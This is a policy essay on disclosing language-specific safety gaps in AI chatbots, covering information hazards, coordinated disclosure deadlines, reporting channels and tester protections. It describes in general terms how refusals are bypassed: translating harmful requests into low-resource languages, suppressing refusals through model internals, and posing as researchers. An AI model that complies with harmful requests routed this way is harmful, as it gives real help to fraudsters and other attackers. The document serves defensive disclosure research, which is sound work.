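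Cheap technical fixes can also make models less useful to speakers. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* cites a method in which a model generates its own safety training data in many languages, which also made the model refuse harmless requests more often. Telling a model to "think in English" may make it safer but worse at tasks that depend on the local language. The paper also cites a better approach, which used only 900 prompts, half of which required local knowledge, and cut the success rate of attacks by more than half. This suggests that a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model may be able to afford a proper fix, at least in languages where it can find people to write the prompts.

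Publishing a gap can discourage investment in a language even when nobody is trying to game the test. The dataset audit warns that readers may take its findings as a reason to stop investing in Hausa data because the data is poor. It argues that the findings support further investment, since Swahili passed the same process that Hausa failed, so the Hausa problem can probably be fixed. A researcher who publishes a language gap can make the same point by reporting what a repair would take, if she knows, and giving a date on which she will retest the model. She should retest it on requests the developer hasn't seen, and also measure refusals of harmless requests.

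## Whether publication helps people who mean harm

A report that pushes a developer to close a gap can also reach people who want the help that the model should refuse. The case for keeping quiet on these grounds, the exploitation argument, has five premises:

1. Some people would misuse the gap.
2. They don't already know about it.
3. Publication gives them something they can use.
4. They do harm before the developer fixes the gap.
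5. The harm outweighs what publication does for defence.

The conclusion depends on all five premises, so a defender of publication only has to show that one is false. But whether a premise is true may depend on the safety gap and on what is published. The same premise may be false for a chatbot's poor replies to people in distress but true for its help with fraud, or false for a one-line warning but true for a file of test requests.

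### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the forms he describes matter here. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable person can work out. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public.

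A set of harmful requests with the model's answers is a data hazard. The idea of asking in another language was an idea hazard when few people had thought of it. A ranking of the languages in which a model refuses least is mainly an attention hazard, because anyone could have run the tests. As Bostrom explains, there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary has to search for the promising ones. A ranking shortens that search, so "it's already public" is a weaker defence of publishing one than it sounds.

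He also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information backfire, because people infer that a secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A developer that threatened a researcher with legal action would probably publicize the gap more than her paper would have.

### What each side gains

Bostrom lists the hazards without weighing them against the benefits of openness. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to weigh the two. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator. OpenAI held back its largest versions in 2019 for fear that they would be used to mass-produce fake news. Critics of that decision relied on arguments from computer security, and two master's students built their own version to show that holding it back was futile.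 Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the security arguments applied to AI.

Their framework starts with what attackers would have learned anyway, by finding it themselves or hearing it from each other. They don't accept the excuse that another researcher will publish soon, because everyone in a field could use it. They say a researcher should instead ask what she would want the whole field to do. They then consider whether attackers can understand and apply what they read. Publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

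Defenders also differ in what they already know and can use. Publication helps them more if it brings more people to work on a solution, if a good solution exists, and if that solution can spread easily. Software flaws fit these conditions well. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users' computers install it automatically.

Shevlane and Dafoe gave three reasons to expect less from disclosure in AI:

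- AI misuse often exploits society rather than software. When criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, the weakness was that people trust a familiar voice, and nobody can patch that.
- Systems that detect AI-generated content may be easy to evade or too intrusive to use. Catching the fake executive might have required monitoring everyone's calls.
- The defenders are often large technology companies, which are well placed to make the discovery themselves, so publication may teach attackers more than it teaches them.

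They concluded, tentatively, that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

This reasoning applies only partly to language gaps. Shevlane and Dafoe were mostly thinking of research that gives people a new tool. A language gap is a fault in an existing product, and a developer that hosts its own model can change it for every user at once. The point about large companies is also weaker here, because a developer with thousands of engineers may have nobody who can judge a reply in the affected language. An outside tester therefore has a good chance of telling the developer something new. Their first reason still applies to what people obtain through the gap, since a well-written scam, for example, works by exploiting trust.

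The closest thing to a reply from the security side is *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* by Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025). They concede that hiding how a system works can make an attack harder. But they object to relying on secrecy, because the flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it and secrecy gives the owner a false sense of safety. They describe how companies and public bodies once released supposedly anonymous records of people's films, searches and health. Experts had voiced doubts for years, but practice changed only after researchers identified people in the data.

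That history is good evidence that demonstrations persuade where warnings don't, which matters when a developer doesn't believe X has a problem. It doesn't show that every demonstration should be public, and Hall and colleagues favour disclosure in stages. They also think the answer on misuse depends on context, and point out that the people affected by a flaw are harder to identify in AI than in ordinary software. So they weaken the presumption of secrecy but don't establish that openness should be the default. No one has settled the matter by measurement either. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports that no public benchmark yet measures the balance between attack and defence for such systems.

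### Whether anyone would use a language gap

Many people misuse AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from early experiments to using generative models on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Some of these people would presumably use a language gap if it got them what they wanted.

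There is little public evidence that anyone has used a published language gap to cause harm. The misuse that companies describe usually works in other ways. Google reports that attackers got around safeguards by posing as students or researchers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 and that their members "bolt AI onto old playbooks". The 2026 report of the same title, published four months later, says some were using different models for different stages of an operation, and someone who can switch models when one refuses has less need to switch languages.

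This is weak evidence that exploitation is rare, though. Companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic said the cases in its September report weren't typical misuse, according to the news site CyberScoop. A company also can't monitor people who run an open model on their own computers. The most serious problem is that the monitoring may share the model's weakness. If a company's filters handle X badly, the company will tend neither to block harmful requests in X nor to find out about them.

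For most protection gaps, the first premise is false. If a chatbot gives poor advice to X speakers who mention self-harm, a stranger gains almost nothing by knowing it, because the harm happens only when a person at risk uses the chatbot herself. Someone could steer a vulnerable person towards a chatbot he knows is unsafe, but he would have easier ways to hurt her. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest in an appendix that their framework also covers unintended harm, with careless users taking the place of attackers. A careless clinic that puts the chatbot in front of X-speaking patients is a more realistic worry, and publication makes that mistake less likely.

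Criminals do use a particular language when they target its speakers. In one case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* series, people used ChatGPT to write deceptive emails in Chinese, Japanese and English, often asking it to adjust the tone or use regional wording. They appear to have picked the languages to suit their victims, as swindlers would whether or not the model refused fewer requests in those languages.

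### What misusers know and can use

People who follow the subject have known since 2023 that models may refuse harmful requests less often in some languages, so a new report wouldn't reveal that. It could reveal which languages have this weakness in a current model, and that could help an attacker somewhat. Trying many languages costs little money, but a company may notice the attempts and ban the account. A reliable list would let the attacker skip the attempts that would fail.

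Criminals who already target speakers of a language have the least need for a published list of safety gaps in it, because they write in that language and see at once whether the model helps. A public report might still attract others, such as a foreign gang that had never considered those speakers as fraud victims. That would harm the community, although even with a cooperative chatbot the gang would still need ways to reach people and collect their money.

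A published gap is more useful to people who mean harm if the model's answers are good. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, noticed that harmful answers obtained through translation were less detailed than those from a well-known English method of attack. Models now handle many more languages well, so this limit is probably weaker. But the gap may also have disappeared or reversed, as it had in some models in the large Stanford test. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which tested AI agents on illicit tasks, found no strong effect of language. The agents' ability on harmless tasks was also similar across languages, so poor performance in some languages wasn't hiding a safety gap.

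An attacker who relies on an old paper may waste his time. A recent measurement of a current model is more useful to him than any number of old ones, and exact test requests are more useful still. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that releasing exact prompts or reusable templates can make misuse easier. Another reason it gives for withholding prompts is that once they are public, nobody can be sure that developers haven't trained their models on them.

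The case for caution has grown stronger in one respect since 2020, when Shevlane and Dafoe could assume that many would-be attackers lacked the skill to apply what they read. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse up to March 2026, and concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in how well they orchestrate the work rather than in technical skill. If AI can supply the missing skill, the Goldilocks zone extends to less skilled attackers, and more readers can act on a technical paper. This matters for papers that describe a method, but hardly for general news about language gaps, which never took much skill to apply.

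### Harm before a fix

Suppose that 100 people would misuse a gap if they knew about it, and that each of them does a fixed amount of harm per day until the developer closes it. The total harm then depends on how many of them know and for how long:

harm = misusers who know × days until the fix × harm per misuser per day

Publication raises the number of misusers who know about a gap and may shorten the time it takes to fix. The fix times used here come from the earlier illustration, in which an undisclosed software flaw takes 100 days to fix and a disclosed one takes 40. The number of misusers who know is invented.

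| Misusers who know without publication | Misusers who know after publication | Misuser-days without publication | Misuser-days with publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,000 | 800 |

With these fixing times, publication reduces harm if it multiplies the number of misusers who know about the gap by less than 2.5. In the second row, where publication turns a well-kept secret into common knowledge, it quadruples the harm. Disagreements over disclosure are largely about whether a real gap resembles the first row or the second.

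The calculation may overstate the benefit of publication, because nobody has shown that publicity speeds up language fixes as much as it speeds up software patches. It may also overstate the harm, because it assumes that the finder publishes at once. If she tells the developer first and publishes only after a working fix, the number of days left for new misusers falls to zero and the fourth premise fails, at least for anyone using the repaired version.

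But the fix may be partial. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports tests of three open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Their internal activity usually still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in the low-resource languages, but the signal was often too weak to trigger a refusal. The researchers strengthened it with a small classifier, adjusted using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language. Refusals of harmful requests in these languages rose to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 9.9% to 12.7%.

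The method closes a little over half of the gap without retraining, with a small downside for ordinary users. This is encouraging for Shevlane and Dafoe's question of whether a good solution exists. But the fix is much less complete than a software patch, since about a third of the harmful requests still got through. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so an outside tester couldn't apply it to a closed product, though the developer could try.

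The fourth premise is backwards for a protection gap. The harm before the fix comes from the model's ordinary use and continues whether or not anyone publishes. Delaying publication prolongs the time in which speakers can't protect themselves.

When criminals target speakers of X, publication could help the victims prepare. Banks and community groups could tell people that a fluent message in X is no longer a sign of an honest sender. Shevlane and Dafoe are sceptical of such advice, arguing that people find it burdensome to adjust to a less trustworthy world and may start to distrust true messages as well. So the report probably protects people better if it reaches those who can block scams than if it only warns everyone to be careful.

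### Two teams and their choices

Yong, Menghini and Bach told OpenAI about their translation method before releasing the 2023 paper, then published it in full, including examples. They acknowledged that their material could help people exploit language models. But they argued that bad actors would eventually discover such a simple method anyway, especially since earlier research had suggested that safety training might not extend to unfamiliar kinds of input. They also hoped that publication would bring more attention to neglected languages.

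Shevlane and Dafoe accept this kind of argument from easy discovery, since it concerns what attackers would find rather than what other researchers would publish. Yong and colleagues also note that other teams released similar findings shortly afterwards, which supports the claim that the weakness was easy to find, at least for people who study language models. But "eventually" could mean months, during which OpenAI might have improved its safeguards, and the researchers don't mention waiting for a fix when they explain their decision. Ease of discovery is also a better reason for revealing the general weakness than for printing examples, which anyone who understood the weakness wouldn't need.

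Aziz and colleagues faced a different situation in June 2026 because the general weakness had been public for nearly three years. Their paper could add only specifics and an explanation. In their ethics statement, they admit that the work could help people identify languages or settings in which a model is more likely to comply. They say they reduced this risk by focusing on aggregate results and internal diagnostics and by leaving out usable examples of successful attacks.

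The two choices differ less than they seem to, because Aziz and colleagues still print a refusal rate for each model in each language, which is the information most likely to create an attention hazard. Their harmful requests come from public collections that they or earlier researchers translated by machine, so withholding examples keeps little from a determined reader, though it does deny a careless or unskilled one ready-made instructions. It also takes almost nothing away from the research, because readers can follow the explanation without seeing a harmful answer. The decision to publish the rates by language is harder to judge. It seems reasonable here, because the rates let other researchers check where the repair works and concern small, older open models rather than leading products. Publishing the same table for a current commercial model would be harder to justify.

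*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents built for cyberattacks and found that half had released their code or prompts. Of those, 70% discussed possible misuse, compared with 44% of the rest, so discussing the danger evidently didn't make researchers more careful with their material. Only four papers in each group included a specific protective step, such as reporting a weakness, restricting access or advising defenders.

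### Harder cases

Some weaknesses appear in many companies' models. Migone found that the higher-risk languages were broadly the same across ten widely used models, though poor translations account for part of the pattern. When a weakness is shared, telling one developer is not enough, because publishing after its fix would expose all the others. If ten developers each had a 90% chance of fixing the problem before a deadline, and their chances were independent, there would be only a 35% chance that all ten fixed it in time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The finder could wait for the slowest, but she may not know every company that uses a vulnerable model, and a secret shared with dozens of companies tends to leak. The more products a weakness affects, the more damage a list of the weakest languages can do, but a general public warning also becomes more useful because it reaches developers she has never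 heard of.

An open-weight model is different because its developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a parallel from 2003, when a researcher showed how someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. He wrote that no simple measure short of replacing the locks would fully prevent this. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. In the calculation above, publication could not bring a fix for the downloaded copies any sooner, so anyone who learned of the gap that way and exploited it would add to the harm.

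The case for silence is weaker if misusers can already get past a model's refusals without a language gap. Aziz and colleagues build on a 2024 discovery that people with access to a model's internals can suppress its refusals directly, so these people have little use for a language gap. Publication would mainly help misusers who reach an open model through a website or app and lack the skill or access to alter it, and the operators of those services can add filters or switch to a newer version. For protection gaps, the fact that released copies can't be recalled is a reason to publish. A clinic may run an old copy for years without hearing from the developer, so a public warning may be the only one it gets.

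The argument that publishing a gap helps people exploit it is strongest when the gap could help someone cause mass casualties. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, notes that people who plan such attacks don't work only in English. It also stresses that the risk depends on whether the model lets a person do materially more than he could with other sources in his language. Ordinary refusal tests don't measure this, because a model may fail to refuse a request in that language and still say nothing useful. A finder who reports only a compliance rate could therefore cause alarm about a gap that gives nobody any real help, and draw attention to it.

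If publication does help people who mean harm, the severity of that harm alone doesn't settle whether to publish, because higher stakes magnify the benefits of disclosure as well as the costs, as Shevlane and Dafoe note. The deciding factor is who needs to know. An X speaker can't do anything useful with the news that a chatbot gives better weapons advice in her language. The developer, other laboratories and government institutes can, and the finder can reach all of them privately. Publication therefore adds little defence beyond what private reporting provides, while the possible harm is enormous.

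The worry is greater because attackers may currently have the advantage over defenders in biology, according to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) acknowledges the argument that broad access to AI may speed up the discovery of countermeasures, but doubts that openness is better on balance for biological risks. Even testing needs care, because translators and annotation services may leak dangerous material. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers increasingly keep such tests private. But if the finder never published anything, a slow developer would be under no pressure to close the gap. A government institute could apply some pressure, and the finder could later publish that a gap existed and the developer had closed it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly suggests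 that researchers register that they are withholding material, and why, then release it once the risk has fallen.

It is now so widely known that chatbots are less reliable in some languages that only the specifics add anything. Suppressing the general fact would keep it from ordinary users, who rarely read research papers, but from hardly any attackers. The specifics vary in risk. An error margin helps a regulator and is worthless to a criminal, while the name of the language helps both. A working request with its answer helps the criminal much more than the regulator, who can ask for it privately.

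### Which premises hold

| Premise | Protection gap | Misuse gap | Gap used against the speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people would misuse it | Rarely true | True, though documented cases are scarce | True |
| They don't already know | Of little importance | False of the general weakness, partly true of a current model's weakest languages | Mostly false, since they already write in the language |
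| Publication gives them something usable | Mostly false | True of working examples, less so of overall rates | Mostly false, unless it attracts new criminals |
| Harm comes before a fix | True, but ordinary use causes it | Depends on timing; hardest to avoid with shared weaknesses and open models | Depends on timing |
| Harm outweighs the defensive gain | False in nearly all cases | Likely with mass-casualty risks, uncertain otherwise | Usually false if banks and community groups can act on the report |

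For a protection gap, the exploitation argument fails at the start, and a developer that uses it to avoid publishing poor results on self-harm deserves suspicion. For an ordinary misuse gap, the argument is a good reason to delay a report or leave out working examples, but seldom to hide that the gap exists. All five premises look strong enough to justify withholding even the language's name only when a gap gives real help towards mass killing, and then only until the developer has fixed the gap.

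## What software vulnerability disclosure teaches

People who find flaws in software have faced a similar dilemma for more than thirty years. Most now follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the vendor first and publish later. Several proposals for disclosing AI flaws copy this procedure, so it matters how much a safety gap in a particular language resembles a software bug.

### From secrecy to deadlines

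At first, people who found software flaws mostly reported them privately to the vendor, which decided whether and when to tell its users. The argument for secrecy was that attackers can't use a flaw they don't know about. CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon centre that passes reports on to vendors, has coordinated them since it opened in 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*.

In the 1990s, many researchers lost patience with vendors that did nothing about private reports and began posting full details of flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, often with code that demonstrated the attack. Supporters of this practice, called full disclosure, argued that attackers often knew about the flaws already, that administrators couldn't defend against flaws they didn't know about, and that only embarrassment made vendors act. Critics answered that the posts helped attackers who could never have found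 the flaws themselves.

In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq that it would publish the flaws it received 45 days after the report, whether or not the vendor had a patch, with exceptions for unusual cases. This compromise gave vendors time to fix flaws before publication but no longer let them block it.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reports that its researchers had spent over a decade letting vendors choose the publication date before it adopted deadlines (Project Zero, 2019, updated July 2025). Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Once the team enforced a 90-day deadline, with short extensions, vendors fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time. This fits the earlier evidence that disclosure speeds up patches, though it isn't a controlled comparison.

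### The procedure and its deadlines

A report normally goes through six steps:

1. The finder sends the vendor a technical description of the flaw and says when she will publish. If the vendor goes silent, she can ask CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that the centre tries to verify the report, decides whether to take the case, and then contacts the vendor itself.
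2. The vendor acknowledges the report. CERT/CC counts its 45 days from its first attempt to make contact, so a vendor gains no time by not replying.
3. The vendor triages the report, which means working out whether it is accurate and how urgent the problem is.
4. The vendor writes a fix, and the finder may help to test it. Project Zero has seen first patches that were incomplete or introduced another flaw.
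5. The deadline arrives, and the finder or coordinator publishes even if the vendor has no fix.
6. Users get an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw and any remedy. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the notice credits the finder unless she objects, and it includes the vendor's own statement even if the vendor disputes the finding.

In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero changed its deadlines on 13 November 2026. For flaws that attackers are already using, the team follows Google's general policy, which Project Zero's *90+30 policy* describes as a seven-day deadline.

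| | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 45 days | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 |
| Attackers already use the flaw | Probably sooner, with no fixed number of days | 7 days |
| Grounds for waiting longer | The fix means changing a standard or the core of an operating system | Rare exceptions, such as the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown |

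Before November, Project Zero waited 30 days after a timely patch so that users could install it. Silvanovich says the wait is now pointless because attackers with language models can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. The team also no longer considers whether a flaw is fixed when deciding when to publish. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and arguing with vendors over whether each one was fixed had become unmanageable.

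The deadline is falling in stages because vendors objected to a sudden cut. They warned that some of them might stop trying if they couldn't meet the deadline. They also feared that flaws with a strict deadline would push more serious ones down the queue. Both problems could easily arise with language gaps. A developer might rush to repair a moderate gap in one language because a researcher has set a deadline, while a worse gap in another language waits because it has no deadline.

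### Announcing a flaw without its details

In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of announcing flaws separately from their technical details. Willis (2025) said the team would publish the vendor, product, report date and deadline about a week after reporting each flaw. It would withhold anything it thought would materially help someone find the flaw.

The trial's main purpose was to help companies that build on other companies' products. A chip maker may finish a fix months before the phone makers that use its chips include it in an update, and until then the phones' owners are still exposed. With early notice, the phone makers know to ask about the fix.

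Project Zero doesn't seem to have published an evaluation of the notices, but its trackers allow a rough one. Of the 38 reports from 2025 with a usable result, vendors had closed 24 (63%) within 90 days, according to Project Zero's figures as of March 2026. The team's figures for earlier reports, going back to 2015, work out at about 85%. This comparison gives no sign that the notices sped up the first fix, though the sample is small and the team had recently turned to chips and drivers, which may take longer to repair.

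There is even less evidence on the trial's main aim. Project Zero has a column for the date when the first known user's device was protected. In November 2026, that column read "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 reports from that year that vendors had closed. Six more reports had passed the deadline without a fix, five of them about Google's own Android software or Pixel phones. After fifteen months, the trackers can't show whether fixes reach people sooner or whether the notices have helped any attackers.

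Early notice could still help with language gaps. Clinics and other companies that build on a model are in the same position as the phone makers, and a notice would let them ask the developer what is wrong. But a notice reveals more about a language gap than about a bug. Every complex program has flaws, so an attacker learns little from hearing that someone has found one in Android. Someone who reads that a model refuses too few harmful requests in language X can exploit the gap just by writing in X. An early notice of a misuse gap would therefore have to leave out the language.

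### How a language gap differs from a bug

Anyone who follows the right steps can usually reproduce a software bug. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that everyone expects a machine-learning model to make some mistakes, so one bad answer usually isn't enough to prove a flaw. The finder has to show a pattern in a fair sample. They add that some failures are unacceptable even once, and a reply that encourages suicide would surely qualify. But one such reply in language X doesn't show that the model does worse in X than in English.

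This makes it easy for a developer to miss a real gap. If a model answers 8% of a set of requests unsafely, a developer who tries 20 of them will see no unsafe answers about 19% of the time (0.92²⁰ ≈ 0.19). The developer could then honestly report that it can't reproduce the problem.

Repairs are also less clear-cut for AI systems than for software. A software vendor can often correct a few lines of code, while Cattell and colleagues note that an AI developer may have to retrain the model, change its design or redefine what it is for. A repair may also work only partly. Aziz and colleagues' classifier, for example, closed a little over half of the gap. Some software vendors now switch off the faulty part of a program instead of patching it, so the difference between software and AI is one of degree, though a large one.

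Someone who finds a software vulnerability can usually keep an old copy of the program and compare it with the patched one. Most people, however, use commercial AI models through a website or app, where the developer can replace the model without users noticing. Outsiders can't reproduce the original result after the model is replaced, so testers need dated records of everything they sent and received.

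A repaired gap can return. Old bugs sometimes return in new software, but developers have less reason to assume that earlier repairs still hold in a newly trained model. Cattell and colleagues recommend keeping the examples from each accepted report and rerunning them on later versions. Developers should also test new requests.

The comparison works better when several vendors share a problem. One faulty component can end up in hundreds of programs, and CERT/CC often shares a report with many vendors, including some whose products turn out to be unaffected. It could do the same with a gap that affects ten chatbots. But the maker of a shared software component can repair it for everyone. If ten models do badly in language X because little safety data exists in that language, each developer has to make its own repair, unless somebody produces better data that they can all use.

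The most important difference is that secrecy protects software users until an attacker finds the flaw, but it doesn't help speakers whom a chatbot harms in ordinary use. A protection gap is therefore like a flaw that attackers are already using. For those flaws, Project Zero gives vendors seven days to release a fix before it publishes details, rather than the usual ninety.

Misuse gaps may also leave attackers less work than bugs do. In 2025, Project Zero defended publishing unfixed flaws partly by arguing that attackers still had to do a lot of work. It usually disclosed only one part of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another flaw. Someone who learns of a language gap may have nothing left to build, so Project Zero's argument is a poor reason to publish the language and the test requests for an unrepaired misuse gap.

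### What carries over

Telling the developer first still makes sense, partly because the developer may spot a mistranslated request or a grading error before the finder publishes a false alarm. A deadline also makes sense, since developers have little commercial reason to hurry for small languages. Crediting the finder is easy, and native speakers who test a model without pay may get no other reward. Users also need an advisory at least as much as software users do, because software users can receive a patch automatically even if they never read security notices, while speakers of the affected language have only the warning until the model improves.

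The 90-day deadline doesn't carry over to AI safety gaps, since Project Zero chose it to suit software patches and is now abandoning it. A developer might add a filter within days but need many months to train a new model. CERT/CC already allows more time when a fix means changing a standard, and retraining is a similar case. The finder could also use two dates, warning speakers of the affected language soon after telling the developer and publishing the full study later.

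Severity should also affect the timing of disclosure more than it does at Project Zero. Silvanovich argues that severity is a poor guide to timing because attackers are as likely to discover a minor flaw as a serious one. That reasoning doesn't apply when ordinary use causes the harm, so warnings about the most dangerous protection gaps should come soonest.

The record of a language gap would be more useful if, instead of ending at "patched", it gave dated test results and said when the next test is due. For example, it could state that a particular version gave unsafe answers to 4% of requests in language X and 3% in English on a given date. Software practice is moving in this direction. Project Zero still records whether a vendor has fixed a flaw, but no longer uses that to decide when to publish.

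### Whether a developer would take the report

Disclosure practices don't help if the developer has no way to receive a report. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws and that only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Ten policies accepted reports of harmful or insecure output, and 12 excluded them. Three accepted reports of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, and eight excluded them.

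Companies' reasons for excluding some reports would rule out many language gaps. Google said that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is a sensible reason to treat a jailbreak as less urgent than the theft of other people's data, but a protection gap harms users in their own sessions. Meta excluded problems that it couldn't reproduce consistently, and OpenAI excluded some that it couldn't fix directly. A statistical gap that needs retraining could be excluded on both grounds.

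Some invitations are broader. Piao and colleagues quote Anthropic as seeking "any reports on model safety concerns" in Claude, which seems broad enough to include a protection gap. OpenAI's safety bounty programme excludes general ways around its content rules unless the finder can show a safety or abuse impact. It considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Poor replies to people in distress clearly meet the first condition, but the second is harder to meet because collecting better training data in a particular language is actionable but hardly a discrete step. A tester could reasonably report a protection gap to either company, but couldn't be sure that it would qualify.

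Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Nine allow public disclosure, but only three let the reporter stay anonymous. Four of the systems belong to developers:

| Form | Accepts | Anonymous reports | Coordination with other organisations | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (through HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
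| Google (AI reward programme) | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (through Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (content report) | Safety incidents | No | No | No |

The one form meant for safety problems offers none of the three features in the last columns. It is also better suited to reporting a single bad answer than a rate of bad answers measured over hundreds of requests. The "yes" entries for coordination may mean little in practice, since the researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The researchers checked the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some details may have changed.

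Three public databases in the survey accept reports of a wider range of problems, cover any company's model, and allow publication. They could record a language gap, though they can't fix it. But many AI researchers told the survey team that they hadn't known about reporting channels, and an ordinary X speaker who gets a dangerous answer is even less likely to know where to report it.

### What protects the tester

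Someone who tests for language gaps may send a model hundreds of harmful requests, which looks much like misuse to the model's developer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that leading developers' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal, and other researchers feared lawsuits.

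"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that developers make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, the company would not take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also stop suspending their accounts. Universities or nonprofits could vouch for testers to keep criminals from posing as researchers, or the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Account access is important for work on language gaps because a tester who loses it can't check whether a repair worked.

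Legal protection has grown since the early 2020s, but it fits security research best. In 2022, the US Department of Justice said it would no longer bring criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, CyberScoop reports. The department defines such research as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability", and a poor answer to someone in distress may be neither. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing testers or closing their accounts, and it doesn't apply in other countries, where many X speakers may live.

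In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs reporting programmes for other companies, released a framework for authorising and legally protecting good-faith AI research. It covers a tester only if the company whose system she is testing has adopted it. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of those that did not. Such clauses normally protect people who follow the company's rules, so a tester should check whether they cover a problem the company considers out of scope.

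Some native speakers may be unable to take part. Piao and colleagues found that 38% of the policies that mentioned AI restricted who could participate, often because of their country or export controls. Such restrictions could keep a Persian speaker in Iran from testing a system in Persian. A member of a persecuted minority may also need anonymity to protect her from her own government rather than from the developer.

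### Procedures designed for AI

Cattell and colleagues propose coordinated flaw disclosure, an adaptation of the software procedure to AI models. The developer first publishes a detailed model card describing the system's intent and scope. A "flaw" is any unexpected behaviour outside that stated intent and scope, so it doesn't have to be a security problem. Someone who finds a flaw submits sample requests with the answers that the model shouldn't have given. The developer can reject the report because the samples don't support it, because the behaviour is out of scope, or because the sample is biased.

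The finder can then appeal to an independent panel, which may ask the developer for its data and review it confidentially. This is the proposal's most useful feature for language gaps because, without a panel, a developer could reject a sound report by citing private statistics that nobody else can check. The panel can also protect the developer from a finder who has selected only the model's worst answers.

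Under the proposal's definition of a flaw, though, bad answers in a language may stop counting as flaws if the developer writes that its model isn't meant for that language. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" rule, which brings an unplanned use into scope once enough people adopt it. They suggest setting the threshold as a share of users or a number of deployments. Either could leave out small language communities, whose members may be at just as much risk individually. The panel can still recommend publishing a serious problem that is out of scope, but it first decides whether the use is common. A better rule for languages would treat as in scope any language in which the developer advertises the model or lets it hold a conversation.

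FLARE-AI, presented in 2026, lets someone who finds a flaw write one report and send it to any number of developers, security bodies and databases. Currently, a person whose report concerns several companies has to fill in a separate form for each. FLARE-AI follows a 2025 paper by Longpre and others in accepting every kind of flaw, whether or not it has caused harm. Only six fields are compulsory, and users can download the report without sending it or leaving a copy on the site's server.

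This tool would help with a gap that ten chatbots share. But its designers' list of the details developers need includes only the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location. It omits the language of the conversation, which would be more informative about a language gap than the location. The designers consulted 49 experts, mostly from North American and European organisations, and acknowledge that they should hear from other regions. They have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs, and developers can still reject the reports it delivers.

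### One report from start to finish

Suppose a linguist who speaks X has the results from the earlier invented example. Model M answered 24 of 300 requests unsafely in X and 9 in English. The requests concern self-harm and medicines, so this is a protection gap. She sends the developer her method, the results and half of the requests, and keeps the other half for a later test. She tells the developer she will publish in 90 days.

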